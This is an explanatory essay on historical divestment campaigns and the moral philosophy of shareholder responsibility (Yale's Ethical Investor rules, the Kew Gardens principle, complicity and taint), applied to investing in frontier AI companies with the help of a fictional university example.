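# Divestment campaigns against apartheid, tobacco, arms and fossil fuels as precedents for the ethics of financing AI

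## What divestment is, and the four campaigns in outline

Divestment is the sale of shares or bonds for ethical or political reasons. Since the 1960s campaigners, many of them students, have pressed universities, churches, cities and pension funds to sell their holdings in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, made cigarettes, built weapons or extracted coal, oil and gas. All these campaigns rested on the claim that people who fund a company, or share in its profits, are partly responsible for what it does. A handful of companies now train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems with enormous sums of investors' money, and some writers on catastrophic risk think the claim applies to those investors too.

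Divestment has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary business use. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) reserve the word for owners who withhold money from a company because they object to what it does, such as a university that sold its General Motors shares in protest at apartheid. A fund that sells its shares in an oil company because it expects poor returns has not divested in this sense. They also distinguish divestment from disinvestment, in which a company gives up physical assets in a country or an industry, as General Motors did when it gave up its South African business. Many accounts of the apartheid period use the two words interchangeably, which makes the old figures hard to compare.

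### Shares, bonds and the funds that hold them

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. It usually gives the holder a vote at the annual meeting and a claim on any profits the company pays out. A bond is a loan. Its holder collects interest and gets the money back on a set date, but has no vote.

Most arguments about divestment concern institutional investors, which pool money and invest it on behalf of others. A pension fund invests workers' contributions to pay for their retirement. An endowment is donated wealth that a university, church or charity invests and means to keep indefinitely, spending only a little each year. *To Divest or to Engage?* (Chambers, Dimson and Quigley, 2019) describes a fairly typical endowment, Cambridge's £3.4 billion fund, which aims to earn five percentage points a year more than inflation and to pay out around 4%. In June 2019 the fund had 59% of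 its money in publicly traded shares but owned almost none of them directly. About 50 outside managers chose the investments. About half of those who handled its public shares ran a separate account for Cambridge, and the rest pooled its money with that of other clients.

How an investor holds its shares affects how easily it can sell them. Suppose a fictional university, Wexcombe, has a $1 billion endowment, including $10 million in shares of a cigarette maker. If Wexcombe holds those shares in its own name, it can sell them immediately. If a manager holds them in a mixed fund, Wexcombe has to persuade the manager to sell, pay for a separate account or leave the fund.

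Index funds make the problem worse because their investors acquire holdings without choosing them. An index fund buys every company on a published list, such as the largest on a stock exchange, usually in proportion to size, and nobody at the fund judges whether a particular company deserves the money. Investors like these funds because they are cheap. When the AI company Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) pointed out that Americans would come to own some of it through the index funds in their retirement plans. This may happen quickly, since the Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that Nasdaq had cut the wait before a newly listed company can enter its index from three months to 15 days.

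Anthropic's listing also illustrates a distinction that is central to much of the divestment debate. A company raises money from investors when it sells new shares or bonds in the primary market. Investors then trade these among themselves in the secondary market, and the company receives nothing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share. Trading then opened at $111.50. If Wexcombe had bought 100,000 shares in the offering, its $8.3 million would have gone to Anthropic, less fees. If it had bought the same number when trading opened, it would have paid $11.15 million to another investor.

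Likewise, when Wexcombe sells its cigarette shares, someone else buys them, and the cigarette maker loses no money. A lower share price might still hurt the company when it next raises money, though economists doubt that past campaigns lowered prices much. Refusing to buy new bonds or invest in a young private company withholds funds more directly, and Chambers and colleagues single out these primary-market investments as where an investor's refusal could affect a company's financing.

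### Selling, excluding, engaging, boycotting

Divestment is easily confused with related practices such as exclusion, a standing rule that a fund will not hold certain companies. Exclusion covers future purchases as well as present holdings, so a fund can exclude cigarette makers without ever having owned one. The rule may be based on a company's products or its conduct. Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania judged companies by their conduct in its early dealings with South Africa. In 1978 it endorsed the Sullivan Principles, a code of fair treatment for the workers of American companies there, and five years later it sold its 6,000 shares in one company that would not adhere to them, according to the college's *1982 Divestment from South Africa*. Students wanted it to sell its shares in the other companies as well.

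Engagement means keeping the shares and using them to vote, propose resolutions and talk to the managers. Histories of divestment tend to conflate it with selling, understandably, because the same people often demanded both. The protest that brought the campus movement against apartheid to national attention was about a vote. In May 1977 Stanford University abstained on a shareholder resolution calling on Ford to leave South Africa. The University of Michigan's *Divestment for Humanity* recounts that students sat in and police arrested 294 of them. An investor can also threaten to sell in order to strengthen its engagement, but it loses its vote once it has sold.

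In a consumer boycott, customers stop buying what the company makes. Unlike a sale of shares, this cuts the company's revenue. State sanctions are imposed by a government, and everyone under its law must obey them. The United States Congress passed sanctions against South Africa in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, after years in which universities and churches had acted on their own. Many campaigners' real goal was such a law, and they used divestment to pursue it.

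### The four campaigns

The American divestment campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule, began with banks. In 1965 two student groups, Students for a Democratic Society and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, held a sit-in at Chase Manhattan in New York over its loans to South Africa, according to a history in The Conversation. Bryn Mawr College's *Student activism history* records that Swarthmore students wrote an open letter the same year asking their college to end its investment in the bank. The movement grew after South African police killed schoolchildren in the Soweto uprising of 1976. Students, churches and some trade unionists asked institutions to sell their shares in any company that operated in South Africa. Hampshire College in Massachusetts did so in 1977. According to a history published by SMU, a university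 in Dallas, 53 American universities had divested by 1984 and 155 by August 1988. Harvard and Columbia were among the later universities to divest.

Health organisations began the tobacco campaign in the 1980s. The American Public Health Association, the American Cancer Society and the World Health Organization decided that owning shares in cigarette companies contradicted their purpose, and sold them. Universities came next. In May 1990 Harvard announced that it had sold nearly $58 million in tobacco holdings, citing the dangers of smoking and the marketing of cigarettes to teenagers and in poor countries. Several public pension funds followed in the mid-1990s, as American states began to sue the industry, and a Massachusetts law required the state's fund to sell. Despite the attention the campaign got, Ansar and colleagues found that only about 80 institutions, out of a likely thousand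 or more, had ever sold tobacco shares on a substantial scale.

Arms divestment has been a series of campaigns with no single founder. Some investors have refused to invest in weapons makers since the 1970s. Later campaigns focused on weapons that injure civilians long after a war or can't be used without harming them, and those against investment in landmines and cluster munitions ran alongside the negotiations that produced treaties banning both. Since 2013 the campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb has published reports naming the companies that make nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them, and has asked those institutions to stop. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 institutions with comprehensive bans on such investments, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the large Dutch pension fund ABP. Universities have been less receptive.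 Students at the University of California, Berkeley, voted for weapons divestment in spring 2026, but officials dismissed the vote, according to The College Fix's *UC Berkeley has no interest in weapons divestment* (2026).

The fossil fuel campaign started at Swarthmore College, when campaigners demanded that the college sell its holdings in coal, oil and gas companies. Ansar and colleagues date this to 2010, and Kemp and colleagues to 2011. The campaign became a national movement in 2012, when the writer Bill McKibben made the case for divestment in *Rolling Stone* and his organisation, 350.org, took it on tour. 350.org asked institutions to freeze new fossil fuel investment immediately and to sell their existing holdings within five years. Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* lists 1,731 institutions, which together hold about $40.76 trillion.

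That last figure is the size of the institutions, not the amount they sold. Ansar and colleagues found in 2013 that American university endowments had only 2 to 3% of their assets in fossil fuel shares. At that rate, Wexcombe would add $1 billion to the total by selling about $20 million of shares. Many commitments cover only coal, and an institution can make one before it sells anything. Harvard said in 2021 that it would let its fossil fuel investments run out, but Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026) accused the university of going back on its word in *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?* They lead the student group that had campaigned for the pledge, so their account is hardly neutral. Elsewhere the campaign is still widening its targets. In June 2026 Cambridge began moving money away from banks that lend to fossil fuel companies, according to Varsity's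 *University begins divestment from banks financing fossil fuels*. The students of 1965 had also targeted bank lending.

Ansar and colleagues see a common sequence in such campaigns: a small group with a special moral objection sells first, then prominent universities and cities, and finally big pension funds and investors abroad. They add that every earlier campaign began in the United States. Their sample was small, as they admit, and the nuclear weapons campaign, run by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, does not fit. The sequence describes the apartheid and tobacco campaigns well enough.

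### Four reasons to sell

Suppose students ask Wexcombe's trustees to sell the $10 million in cigarette shares. The students might give any of four reasons, and campaigners have usually given several at once.

The argument from taint is that a part-owner of a company shares in its wrongs, so Wexcombe should own no part of the cigarette business even if selling changes nothing. The argument from leverage depends entirely on selling having an effect. If enough investors refuse to put money into the company, it must offer a higher return to attract others, which gives it a reason to change its conduct. The argument from stigma relies on the effect of the announcement. When a respected university publicly treats cigarette making as disreputable, legislators, business partners, customers and potential recruits may start to do the same. Finally, part of Wexcombe's scholarship money exists because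 smokers fell ill, and the argument from benefiting from harm is that it is wrong to accept such gains, whoever caused the illness.

These lead to different choices. If Wexcombe sells quietly and tells nobody, it removes the taint but adds nothing to the stigma. If it holds the shares but gives every dividend to a cancer hospital, it no longer keeps the income but is still an owner. And if leverage is the whole point, Wexcombe might do better to ignore its old shares and decline to buy the company's next bonds.

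### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write, program, do mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier AI companies, which train these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. An investor may be buying into a company that does little except AI, or into one that also has a search advertising or satellite business.

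The case for treating AI companies like the earlier targets begins with how much harm AI could do. Kemp and colleagues, who study global catastrophes, worry about AI systems that entrench authoritarian governments, set off an arms race or undermine nuclear deterrence, and they list advanced AI among the technologies that could contribute to disasters killing a tenth of humanity or more. They argue that it is immoral to fund or profit from endangering future generations, whichever technology is responsible. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) noted that the record share sale went ahead despite wider public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods.

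But the analogy has an obvious gap, because the AI catastrophe that Kemp and colleagues fear has not happened. Cigarettes had already killed millions of people by the time Harvard sold its tobacco shares, and apartheid was in force when the Stanford students held their sit-in. Kemp and colleagues call the likelihood of many such AI risks highly uncertain and possibly very low, and informed people disagree widely about it. It is also unclear who the villain would be, since some of the companies building the most powerful systems also do leading research on making them safe. For that reason Kemp and colleagues rated AI only "mixed" on whether a campaign would have a convincing villain, and they rated investors' leverage over it "medium". They knew of no campaign to redirect money away from dangerous AI. For technologies that can do both good and harm, they recommended that investors start by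 agreeing guidelines with the companies, then monitor who keeps to them and escalate against those that do not.

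## The duty to avoid and correct social injury

Since April 1972, Yale University's procedure for escalating against companies has been to vote its shares and talk to managers first, and to sell only if that fails. It comes from *The Ethical Investor*, a short book by John Simon, a law professor at Yale, and Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, two students at its divinity school. The New Journal's *By the Book* traces the book to a student group that wanted Yale to use its influence against apartheid. Powers and Gunnemann published an article about the idea in *The Christian Century*, hoping that J. Irwin Miller, a Yale trustee and devout Christian, would notice it. Yale's chaplain recommended the article to Miller, and the trustees agreed to meet the students. When the university's president asked for Miller's opinion, Miller said he saw nothing wrong with accountability. The book came out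 of a seminar in 1969–70 that worked out the details. Its last seven pages contain the policy, and the rest is a defence of it.

### Why a shareholder's silence counts as harm

Simon, Powers and Gunnemann distinguish negative injunctions, which forbid people to cause harm, from affirmative duties, which require people to do good. Negative injunctions bind practically everyone, all the time. Affirmative duties must have limits, since nobody can relieve all the suffering in the world and people reasonably choose different causes. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann call the duty to avoid and correct the injuries one causes the "moral minimum".

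They apply the moral minimum to companies too. Mundheim, in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, gives the example of a company that expands a factory. It may have to soften the disruption this causes in the area, but it has no obligation to improve conditions that would have existed anyway. Peat (1973), in *Book Review*, found the distinction extremely useful because it avoids the usual quarrel over whether companies exist only to make profits. Someone who thinks companies are hopeless at promoting the general welfare can still object when one poisons a river.

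The shareholder's duty is harder to establish than the company's, because the shareholder has poisoned nothing. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann hold that a part-owner has no right to stay silent while the company injures people, and must do what it can to prevent or correct the injury. They class this duty under the negative injunction. On their view, a university that votes to stop the pollution is meeting its part of the company's obligation, rather than doing the people downstream a kindness.

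If correcting the company were classified as an affirmative duty, Wexcombe, the fictional university with the cigarette shares, could reply that it already does enough good by teaching and awarding scholarships. But that good doesn't excuse it from a duty not to injure people. Cost can still excuse a university, though Mundheim notes that whoever claims the cost is too high has the burden of proof.

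### What counts as social injury

Yale University's *Ethical Investing Policy* follows the book in defining social injury as the "injurious impact" of a company's activities on "consumers, employees, or other persons". This includes, in particular, breaking national or international rules that protect people's health, safety or basic freedoms, or making those rules harder to enforce. It does not include merely doing business with another company that causes social injury, so selling chips to a reckless AI developer would not in itself count. The University of Toronto has used the same definition almost word for word.

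A company can cause social injury without breaking any law. *The Ethical Investor* counts it as social injury when the company in its first hypothetical case discharges waste into waterways while complying with weak pollution laws. It would even count an inflationary price rise. Mundheim asked where this would stop, and whether a cosmetics company would be guilty of diverting resources to frivolities. The book would decide such cases by what substantial numbers of people in the university appear to think. If opinion is unclear or badly divided, the university makes no finding. The book therefore finds no social injury in the case of a company that supplies computers for missile launchers in Egypt.

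Yale has since narrowed the standard. In 1989 a committee of its trustees limited shareholder action to cases of "substantial social injury" that the university could judge by criteria on which academics broadly agree. In 2013 the committee advised against supporting resolutions about conduct that respects the letter and intent of laws reached through democratic compromise. Under that rule, Yale might well take no action against the polluter in the book's first case, although it allows exceptions and has made them for tobacco and private prisons.

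### The Kew Gardens principle

Simon, Powers and Gunnemann used the murder of Kitty Genovese to explain why someone who did not cause a harm may still have to act. Winston Moseley stabbed Genovese, a 28-year-old bar manager, near her home in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York, in the early hours of 13 March 1964. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched the killing and that none had called the police during the attack. The story came to be told as a lesson about city life, and it prompted psychologists to study the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present.

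The story was largely wrong. Researchers who checked the records found no evidence that 38 people had watched. Moseley attacked Genovese twice, the second time inside a building where hardly anyone could see, and many of the neighbours had heard cries without understanding them. One neighbour shouted and drove Moseley off for a while, and another held Genovese as she lay dying. But a couple of people seem to have understood what was happening and done nothing. In 2016 the Times admitted that it had grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived.

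The Kew Gardens principle has four conditions. Suppose a chemical company is poisoning a town's wells, and Wexcombe owns some of its shares.

- **Need.** Someone must be in serious trouble. The people drinking from the wells are falling ill, which is clearly enough.
- **Proximity.** This mainly means knowledge. The authors blamed the neighbours because being close had let them know that someone was in danger, and they would not have blamed a deaf neighbour next door. Wexcombe may be a thousand miles from the town, but it meets this condition once it learns about the wells.
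- **Capability.** There must be something the bystander can reasonably do. Nobody had to step in front of the knife, but a telephone call was easy. Wexcombe can't order the company to stop, but it can write to the managers and vote.
- **Last resort.** The less likely it is that anyone else will help, the stronger the duty. If the state is about to close the plant, Wexcombe has less reason to step in.

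When someone meets these conditions and does nothing, the authors treat the omission as a breach of the duty not to cause harm. Peat called the reliance on this principle one of the book's major weaknesses because it used a metaphor where an argument was needed. Peat also complained that the authors gave too little attention to the legal question of whether an act is closely enough connected to a harm to count as its cause. In Peat's view, they also failed to examine what an investor is, or to separate trading in the secondary market from supplying new capital.

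Peat was right about the gap. A bystander's duty falls on anyone who knows about a harm and can help, so it would also fall on a famous university that owned no shares in the chemical company. Yet the book limits a university's duty to companies whose shares it owns. The murder adds little to the argument if the duty comes from ownership, but if it comes from knowledge and the ability to help, Wexcombe can't escape it by selling its shares.

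The errors in the newspaper story weaken the principle less, because it is a judgement about what people should have done in the position the story described. That judgement can still hold even though most of the neighbours were never in that position. Most did not meet the proximity condition because what they heard in the night was ambiguous. An endowment whose outside managers pick its shares may know equally little about its holdings, but it can ask the managers.

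### From a vote to a sale

Members of the Yale community take their complaints to the Advisory Committee on Investor Responsibility, which has two students, two alumni, two professors and two staff members. It advises a committee of trustees, which makes recommendations to the full board, the Yale Corporation.

If Yale finds that a company causes social injury, it votes for shareholder resolutions that would reduce the injury, unless the proposed remedy is ineffective or unreasonable. It won't vote on political questions unrelated to the company's business. If a correction would put the company at a serious disadvantage against rivals that do the same harm, Yale doesn't force it to change alone until it has decided that no one can change the whole industry. Where only a government could properly fix the problem, Yale limits itself to urging the managers to ask for government action.

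Yale sells when the injury is grave and the combined pressure from Yale and other shareholders is unlikely to end the grave part within a reasonable time. According to The New Journal, the book also allows a university to sell if ending the injury would make the investment unprofitable, or if the university expects to sell the shares anyway before a shareholder campaign could finish. In extraordinary circumstances, Yale need not act if doing so would damage its educational work, for instance by dividing the campus or provoking a government to retaliate.

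Private investments need different treatment because they have no shareholder resolutions to vote on. If one of Yale's private managers causes social injury, the university can complain to the manager, end the relationship or, ultimately, sell its stake in the partnership.

*The Ethical Investor* favors voting shares over selling them, partly on the grounds that sales achieve so little. Students in the original seminar found that divestment lowered a company's share price for 24 hours, after which other investors bought at the discount. A university that sells its shares is, in the book's comparison, like an infantryman in a war film who has run out of ammunition and throws his rifle at the enemy. Simon defended Harvard's decision about its shares in the oil company Gulf on similar lines in a 1972 letter to the Harvard Crimson, which had the same title as the book. Harvard had committed itself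 to investigating and trying to correct Gulf's practices, which Simon thought no other university had done for a company in which it held shares.

### Yale's decisions since 1978

Yale followed the procedure fairly closely in South Africa. According to the history in Yale University's *Ethical Investing Policy*, in 1978 the university began talks with every American company in which it held shares that operated there, pressing for fair employment and an end to segregation. In 1986 it sent a ten-member delegation to inspect companies. Between 1978 and 1994 it sold its shares in 17 companies, worth about $23 million, after deciding that they would not comply. Campaigners wanted universities to sell their shares in every company operating in the country, but Yale judged each company individually. It acted faster on Sudan in 2006. Its advisory committee found that oil companies were helping to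 sustain a government responsible for genocide in Darfur, and the trustees barred investment in some of them, though Yale held shares in only one of those barred.

Yale University's *Climate Change* records that the trustees' committee first chose engagement over divestment from fossil fuels in 2014. Yale promised to support reasonable resolutions on emissions and climate policy, and its chief investment officer, David Swensen, asked outside managers to avoid companies that refused to acknowledge the costs of climate change. Yale later sold its direct holdings in coal and tar sands, as Chambers and colleagues note, but its committee often argued that consumers should use less fuel and governments should regulate it. Gunnemann, one of the three men who wrote the rules, had by then come to support divestment.

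The trustees changed course in April 2021, after years of protests and sit-ins (Yale Daily News, 2021). They adopted separate principles for fossil fuel producers, under which Yale would divest from companies with high greenhouse gas emissions relative to the energy they supply (Yale Daily News, 2021). Yale then had an estimated $800 million invested in fossil fuels. By early 2022, it had ruled out investing in ExxonMobil and Chevron (Yale Daily News, 2022).

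Yale's policy on investing in weapons companies depends largely on who their customers are. In 2018 a professor asked the university to divest from companies that make or sell military-style rifles. Yale found that retailers supplying assault weapons to the public cause grave social injury, and barred investment in them. It still allowed investment in manufacturers because soldiers and police use such weapons for sanctioned purposes. In April 2024 it extended the ban to manufacturers that sell to the public. But, as the Yale Daily News reported in *How much does Yale invest in military weapons manufacturing?*, the advisory committee concluded that making military weapons for authorised sales did not cause grave social injury.

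Students challenged that conclusion in November 2024 by asking the committee to rule out weapons makers, a data analytics company and the oil company BP (Yale Daily News, 2024). In January 2026 the committee turned down requests covering weapons makers, BP and other fossil fuel companies, and the data analytics firm Palantir, according to The College Fix's *Yale activists strike out on oil, Israel, and weapons divestment*. Students had accused Palantir of enabling abuses against immigrants and Palestinians. The committee's chair said the proposals did not meet the criteria and pointed to the "very high bar" in *The Ethical Investor*, according to a Yale Daily News report reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). The decision left BP eligible for investment, four years after Yale had ruled out ExxonMobil and Chevron.

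In the latest dispute, over gambling, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, urged Yale in November 2026 to disclose any holdings in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and to divest from companies that break state law. Moody (2026), in *Connecticut Warns Yale Over Prediction Markets*, reports that students had found signs of links to these markets in Yale's financial documents. Yale would not say whether it had such links, and cited its investor responsibility policies. Two of the companies the students named, Kalshi and Coinbase, have sued Connecticut over its attempts to regulate the industry, so the courts have yet to settle whether there is any breach of the law for Yale to object to.

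### Waiting for someone else

In the Kew Gardens principle, "last resort" means that a bystander should act if nobody else will, whereas in Yale's procedure it means that Yale should sell if no other method works. Either condition can be used as an excuse for waiting.

Simon, Powers and Gunnemann gave last resort less weight than the other conditions because it could give everyone an excuse not to act. Each of the 38 neighbours could have told himself that 37 others might help, and in a large company or a crowded city it is hard to know who else might step in. Where there is need, proximity and capability, the three writers presumed that one should act.

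Their guidelines partly undo this. Mundheim points out that a university should normally take up a question only when other shareholders raise it, and that it may not buy shares in order to campaign. If every shareholder followed these rules, there would be no resolutions to vote on. The guidelines therefore depend on shareholders who act differently, such as Campaign GM, a group formed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, which bought 12 General Motors shares in 1970 and used them to propose three resolutions.

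The rule on selling has a similar problem. The book tells a university not to sell while it "or anyone else" can do something about the harm in the reasonably near future. Wexcombe must therefore keep its shares for as long as some larger shareholder might succeed, and that shareholder may be counting on a still larger one. This isn't as bad as the silence of the neighbours, since the shareholders have to keep voting while they wait. But the guidelines don't say how long a "reasonable period" is. Yale engaged with fossil fuel companies for about seven years before it adopted its 2021 principles. Announcing a deadline at the start would remove much of the difficulty.

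Selling the shares after these steps doesn't correct anything either. The book says that the university should "disaffiliate", which sounds more like avoiding taint than helping the victims.

### What a small shareholder can do

If the cigarette company is worth $100 billion, Wexcombe's $10 million gives it one vote in 10,000. A holding that small will almost never decide a resolution, whereas a single telephone call might have brought the police to Kew Gardens. Peat thought the principle amounted to doing whatever one can, however futile it looks.

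Universities had more influence than their holdings suggest. They owned roughly $8 billion of shares when Mundheim wrote, and their trustees often sat on the boards of other large investors. Ownership was also concentrated. Mundheim cites a government study which found that five or fewer institutions controlled at least a tenth of the votes in more than half of America's billion-dollar companies in 1969. A university that persuaded a few of these institutions could make managers pay attention. Publicity also helped. Campaign GM's resolutions lost heavily, but General Motors later took steps consistent with them.

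So capability depends on who the shareholder is as well as how much it owns. Yale can embarrass a company more than a retired teacher with the same number of shares can. Mundheim suggested letting universities ignore an issue when their stake is trivial, which makes sense for expensive steps such as an investigation or a lawsuit. It makes less sense for voting, which takes almost no effort once someone has read the resolution. However few shares Wexcombe has, it has no good excuse for voting to let the company keep poisoning the wells. But a duty to vote decently is much weaker than a duty to correct the company, and an investor in a pooled fund may not even have a vote.

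## Taint from ownership and profit from harm

Wexcombe can vote against its cigarette company every year, but it can't stop the company from making cigarettes. Langtry, in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, an address to Australian ethicists in 2001, argues that a small investor that knows about persistent wrongdoing and can't stop it shouldn't own the shares. A large investor may buy into such a company if it has the votes to stop the wrongdoing and intends to use them. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann would have had Wexcombe keep its shares for as long as some bigger shareholder might succeed in stopping the wrongdoing.

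This is a carefully developed version of the taint argument. Like the argument from benefiting from harm, it could hold even if the company never noticed that Wexcombe had divested.

### Acting on the shareholder's behalf

Langtry's argument depends on what it means to act on someone's behalf. If Alice tells an agent to buy her a luxury car and the agent picks a Jaguar, the agent bought it on her behalf even though she never authorised a Jaguar. Instructions normally exclude crime and dangerous methods implicitly, so Alice need not be responsible if her messenger speeds and hits someone. But these limits don't always apply. A gang boss who sends a man to collect a debt has authorised violence if that is how the gang collects debts.

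Langtry thinks the directors' authority comes only from the shareholders, who elect them and can remove them, so he treats the board as the agent of every shareholder, however small. If the board tolerates wrongdoing for years, the usual limits no longer apply and the company does wrong on behalf of everyone who owns a share. By selling its shares, Wexcombe can stop the company from selling cigarettes on its behalf, though not from selling them altogether. Langtry doubts that a stern letter to the board would be enough, since the board remains the agent of anyone who keeps the shares. He allows that readers who disagree about the letter could accept a weaker rule, under which a small shareholder may keep its shares if it actively distances itself.

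Langtry applies the same reasoning to funds. Someone who buys into a fund whose policy will predictably lead it to hold shares in tobacco growers and arms sellers is in much the same position as someone who buys those shares directly. That would rule out most index funds. He excuses some people whose jobs force them into a particular pension scheme, though they may have a duty to lobby its trustees. Wexcombe can't use this excuse, because it chooses its own managers. Daskal (2013), in *Saving for Retirement without Harming Others*, also holds that individual investors typically share responsibility for the harms companies do, and wants the American government to require workplace retirement plans to offer ethical options.

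Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, reaches a similar view through the example of a burglar who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. If you lend the money, or provide it in return for the loot, you seem partly responsible for the burglaries. In a second version, the burglar sells thousands of tradable certificates, and you buy one for a cent from an earlier holder, hoping to resell it. You have enabled nothing and may never see any loot, but something still seems wrong. Sandbu's explanation is that the burglar is now working for you. The founders of a company jointly delegate their decisions to a board, and everyone who later buys a share takes on the position of a founder.

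Sandbu thinks bondholders bear a lighter responsibility than shareholders because they only have a contract with the company. Oddly, this implies that if Wexcombe sold its cigarette shares and spent the $10 million on the company's new bonds, it would become less complicit even though the company would now receive its money. Sandbu accepts that serious enough wrongdoing could oblige bondholders to sell too.

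Mere association is a weaker ground than either of these. According to *Divestment from Fossil Fuel Companies*, Harvard's president, Derek Bok, explained in 1990 that the university did not want "to be associated with" companies whose products cause unjustifiable risks. Sandbu objects that this kind of taint falls on the wrong people. The public often stigmatised innocent employees of Lehman Brothers and BP for their employers' misdeeds, and hardly blamed the investors.

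The agency argument also has a weakness. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, points out that in law directors act for the corporation as a whole, and that American boards need not obey shareholder resolutions. Sandbu replies that the question is moral rather than legal, and that founders set up a company so that its managers will pursue the founders' goals. That is a good answer about founders, but it is less convincing about someone who bought a few shares on the stock exchange and has never thought about the board. Langtry would say that people who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by its terms, but those people at least had the terms in front of them.

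### Taking part and contributing

In his book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to explain how individuals can be accountable for harms that huge numbers of people cause together. *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (Hormio, 2017) recounts one of his examples, which is owning stock in a company that does business in a country whose government does not tolerate political opposition. Kutz rejects the principle that people are accountable only for harms to which their own conduct made a difference, because then nobody would be accountable for many of the worst harms. He thinks people are accountable if they act with the idea of doing their part in a joint project. An employee who cares only about her salary still takes part in what her company does.

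In a passage that Smith quotes, Kutz writes that shareholders "have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock". He holds them accountable only for repair, so if the company can't compensate the people it has injured, its shareholders should pay in proportion to their shares. That would oblige Wexcombe to help compensate the victims, but it is no obvious reason to sell.

Smith doubts that shareholders take part in companies even to this extent. An index investor, a worker whose employer picks the pension fund and a Singaporean whom the law requires to save in a state fund are not trying to do their part in any particular company. She guesses that fewer than a quarter of investors evaluate a company's plans. In her view, shareholders take part instead in the stock market, which rewards profits however companies make them, so they are responsible only for their tainted gains. If she is right, Wexcombe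 doesn't escape this responsibility by selling its cigarette shares and buying others. Her objection is much weaker once students have named the cigarette company to the trustees, because trustees who then vote to keep the shares can hardly claim that they never had the company in mind.

The philosopher Lawrence Torcello makes a far graver charge in *The Acceleration of Global Warming as Crime Against Humanity*. He argues that companies and politicians who foreseeably speed up warming commit a crime against humanity, and that universities that keep fossil fuel shares are complicit in it. He concedes that international law doesn't recognise this crime. His test of complicity, taken from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise*, requires only that a person knowingly contribute to someone else's wrongdoing, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose.

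Universities certainly know enough about climate change to meet half of that test, but they don't always meet the other half, which is contribution. Torcello writes that they contribute "in a directly financial way", which is true when they buy new shares and bonds but false when they buy shares from another investor. The gravity of the crime might make even a tiny contribution damning, but there must still be a contribution. His other accusation, collaboration, partly avoids this problem. Fossil fuel shares would lose value if governments acted seriously on climate change, so a university that knows this and keeps them for profit is betting that governments won't.

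### Refusing the gain

The fossil fuel campaign turned the benefit argument into the slogan that if it is wrong to wreck the climate, it is wrong to profit from the wreckage. Hans Oberdiek, a Swarthmore philosophy professor who had urged the college to divest over apartheid, called the moral arguments for fossil fuel divestment "very weak" in The Daily Gazette's *Philosophy Professors Discuss Morality of Divestment* (2015). In a comment under the article, he made one exception for the idea that the college should not benefit from companies that are ruining the world. He found that idea powerful but still argued that the college should not divest.

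Sandbu rejects profit from harm as a ground of responsibility. Shareholders in a burglar alarm company profit from burglary without being responsible for it. Someone who sells insurance against a company's default gains and loses much as a lender does, but it would be absurd to hold the insurer as responsible as the lender for what the company does. If a dividend is different because it comes from the wrongdoer, Sandbu says, then the investor's responsibility rests on the legal tie to the company rather than on the benefit.

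This is a good objection to the claim that benefiting from a wrong makes one responsible for it. But the benefit argument can be made without that claim. Someone who innocently inherits a stolen painting is not to blame for the theft, yet she ought to give the painting back when she learns where it came from. Wexcombe might likewise have a duty to give its cigarette money to sick smokers, even if it has not wronged them.

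The painting has one rightful owner, whereas there are millions of smokers, most of whom chose to buy cigarettes, and none of them can identify any money in Wexcombe's accounts as stolen. But Wexcombe's position is worse than the heir's in another respect, because the theft is over, while the company will sell more cigarettes next year, partly to pay that year's dividend.

### What Wexcombe owes after selling

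Suppose Wexcombe bought its cigarette shares twenty years ago for $4 million and has since collected $3 million in dividends. It now sells them to a pension fund at the market price of $10 million. The fund then owns the shares, and Wexcombe keeps a gain of $9 million, with $6 million from the rise in price and $3 million from dividends.

If taint is the only worry, Wexcombe need do nothing more about future sales, because the company now sells cigarettes on the pension fund's behalf rather than Wexcombe's. But as Langtry notes, withdrawing an agent's authority normally doesn't change the past, so Wexcombe still bears some responsibility for twenty years of cigarette sales. Langtry doesn't quantify that responsibility.

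Kutz's duty of repair does produce a figure. Say the company goes bankrupt owing smokers $20 billion that it can't pay. Wexcombe owned one share in every 10,000, so its part would be $2 million. But the rule also has to specify when ownership counts. If whoever owns the shares at the time of the bankruptcy has to pay, the pension fund pays all $2 million and Wexcombe avoids paying by having sold early. Since Kutz bases the duty on taking part, it makes more sense to charge whoever owned the shares when the company did the harm.

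Under the benefit argument, the sale has achieved nothing, because Wexcombe still has the $9 million. How much it should give up depends on whether it may keep what it would have made without investing in cigarettes. If the original $4 million would have grown to $5 million in other companies, cigarettes made Wexcombe $4 million better off, and it should give up that amount. Under a stricter rule against keeping any proceeds from cigarettes, it should give up all $9 million. Either way, the money should presumably go towards treating smokers.

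The sale price comes partly from future harm. If the shares pay $500,000 a year, buyers who want a 5% return will pay $10 million for them, but only because they expect the company to keep selling cigarettes for decades. By selling, Wexcombe has in effect collected its share of the profit from those sales in advance.

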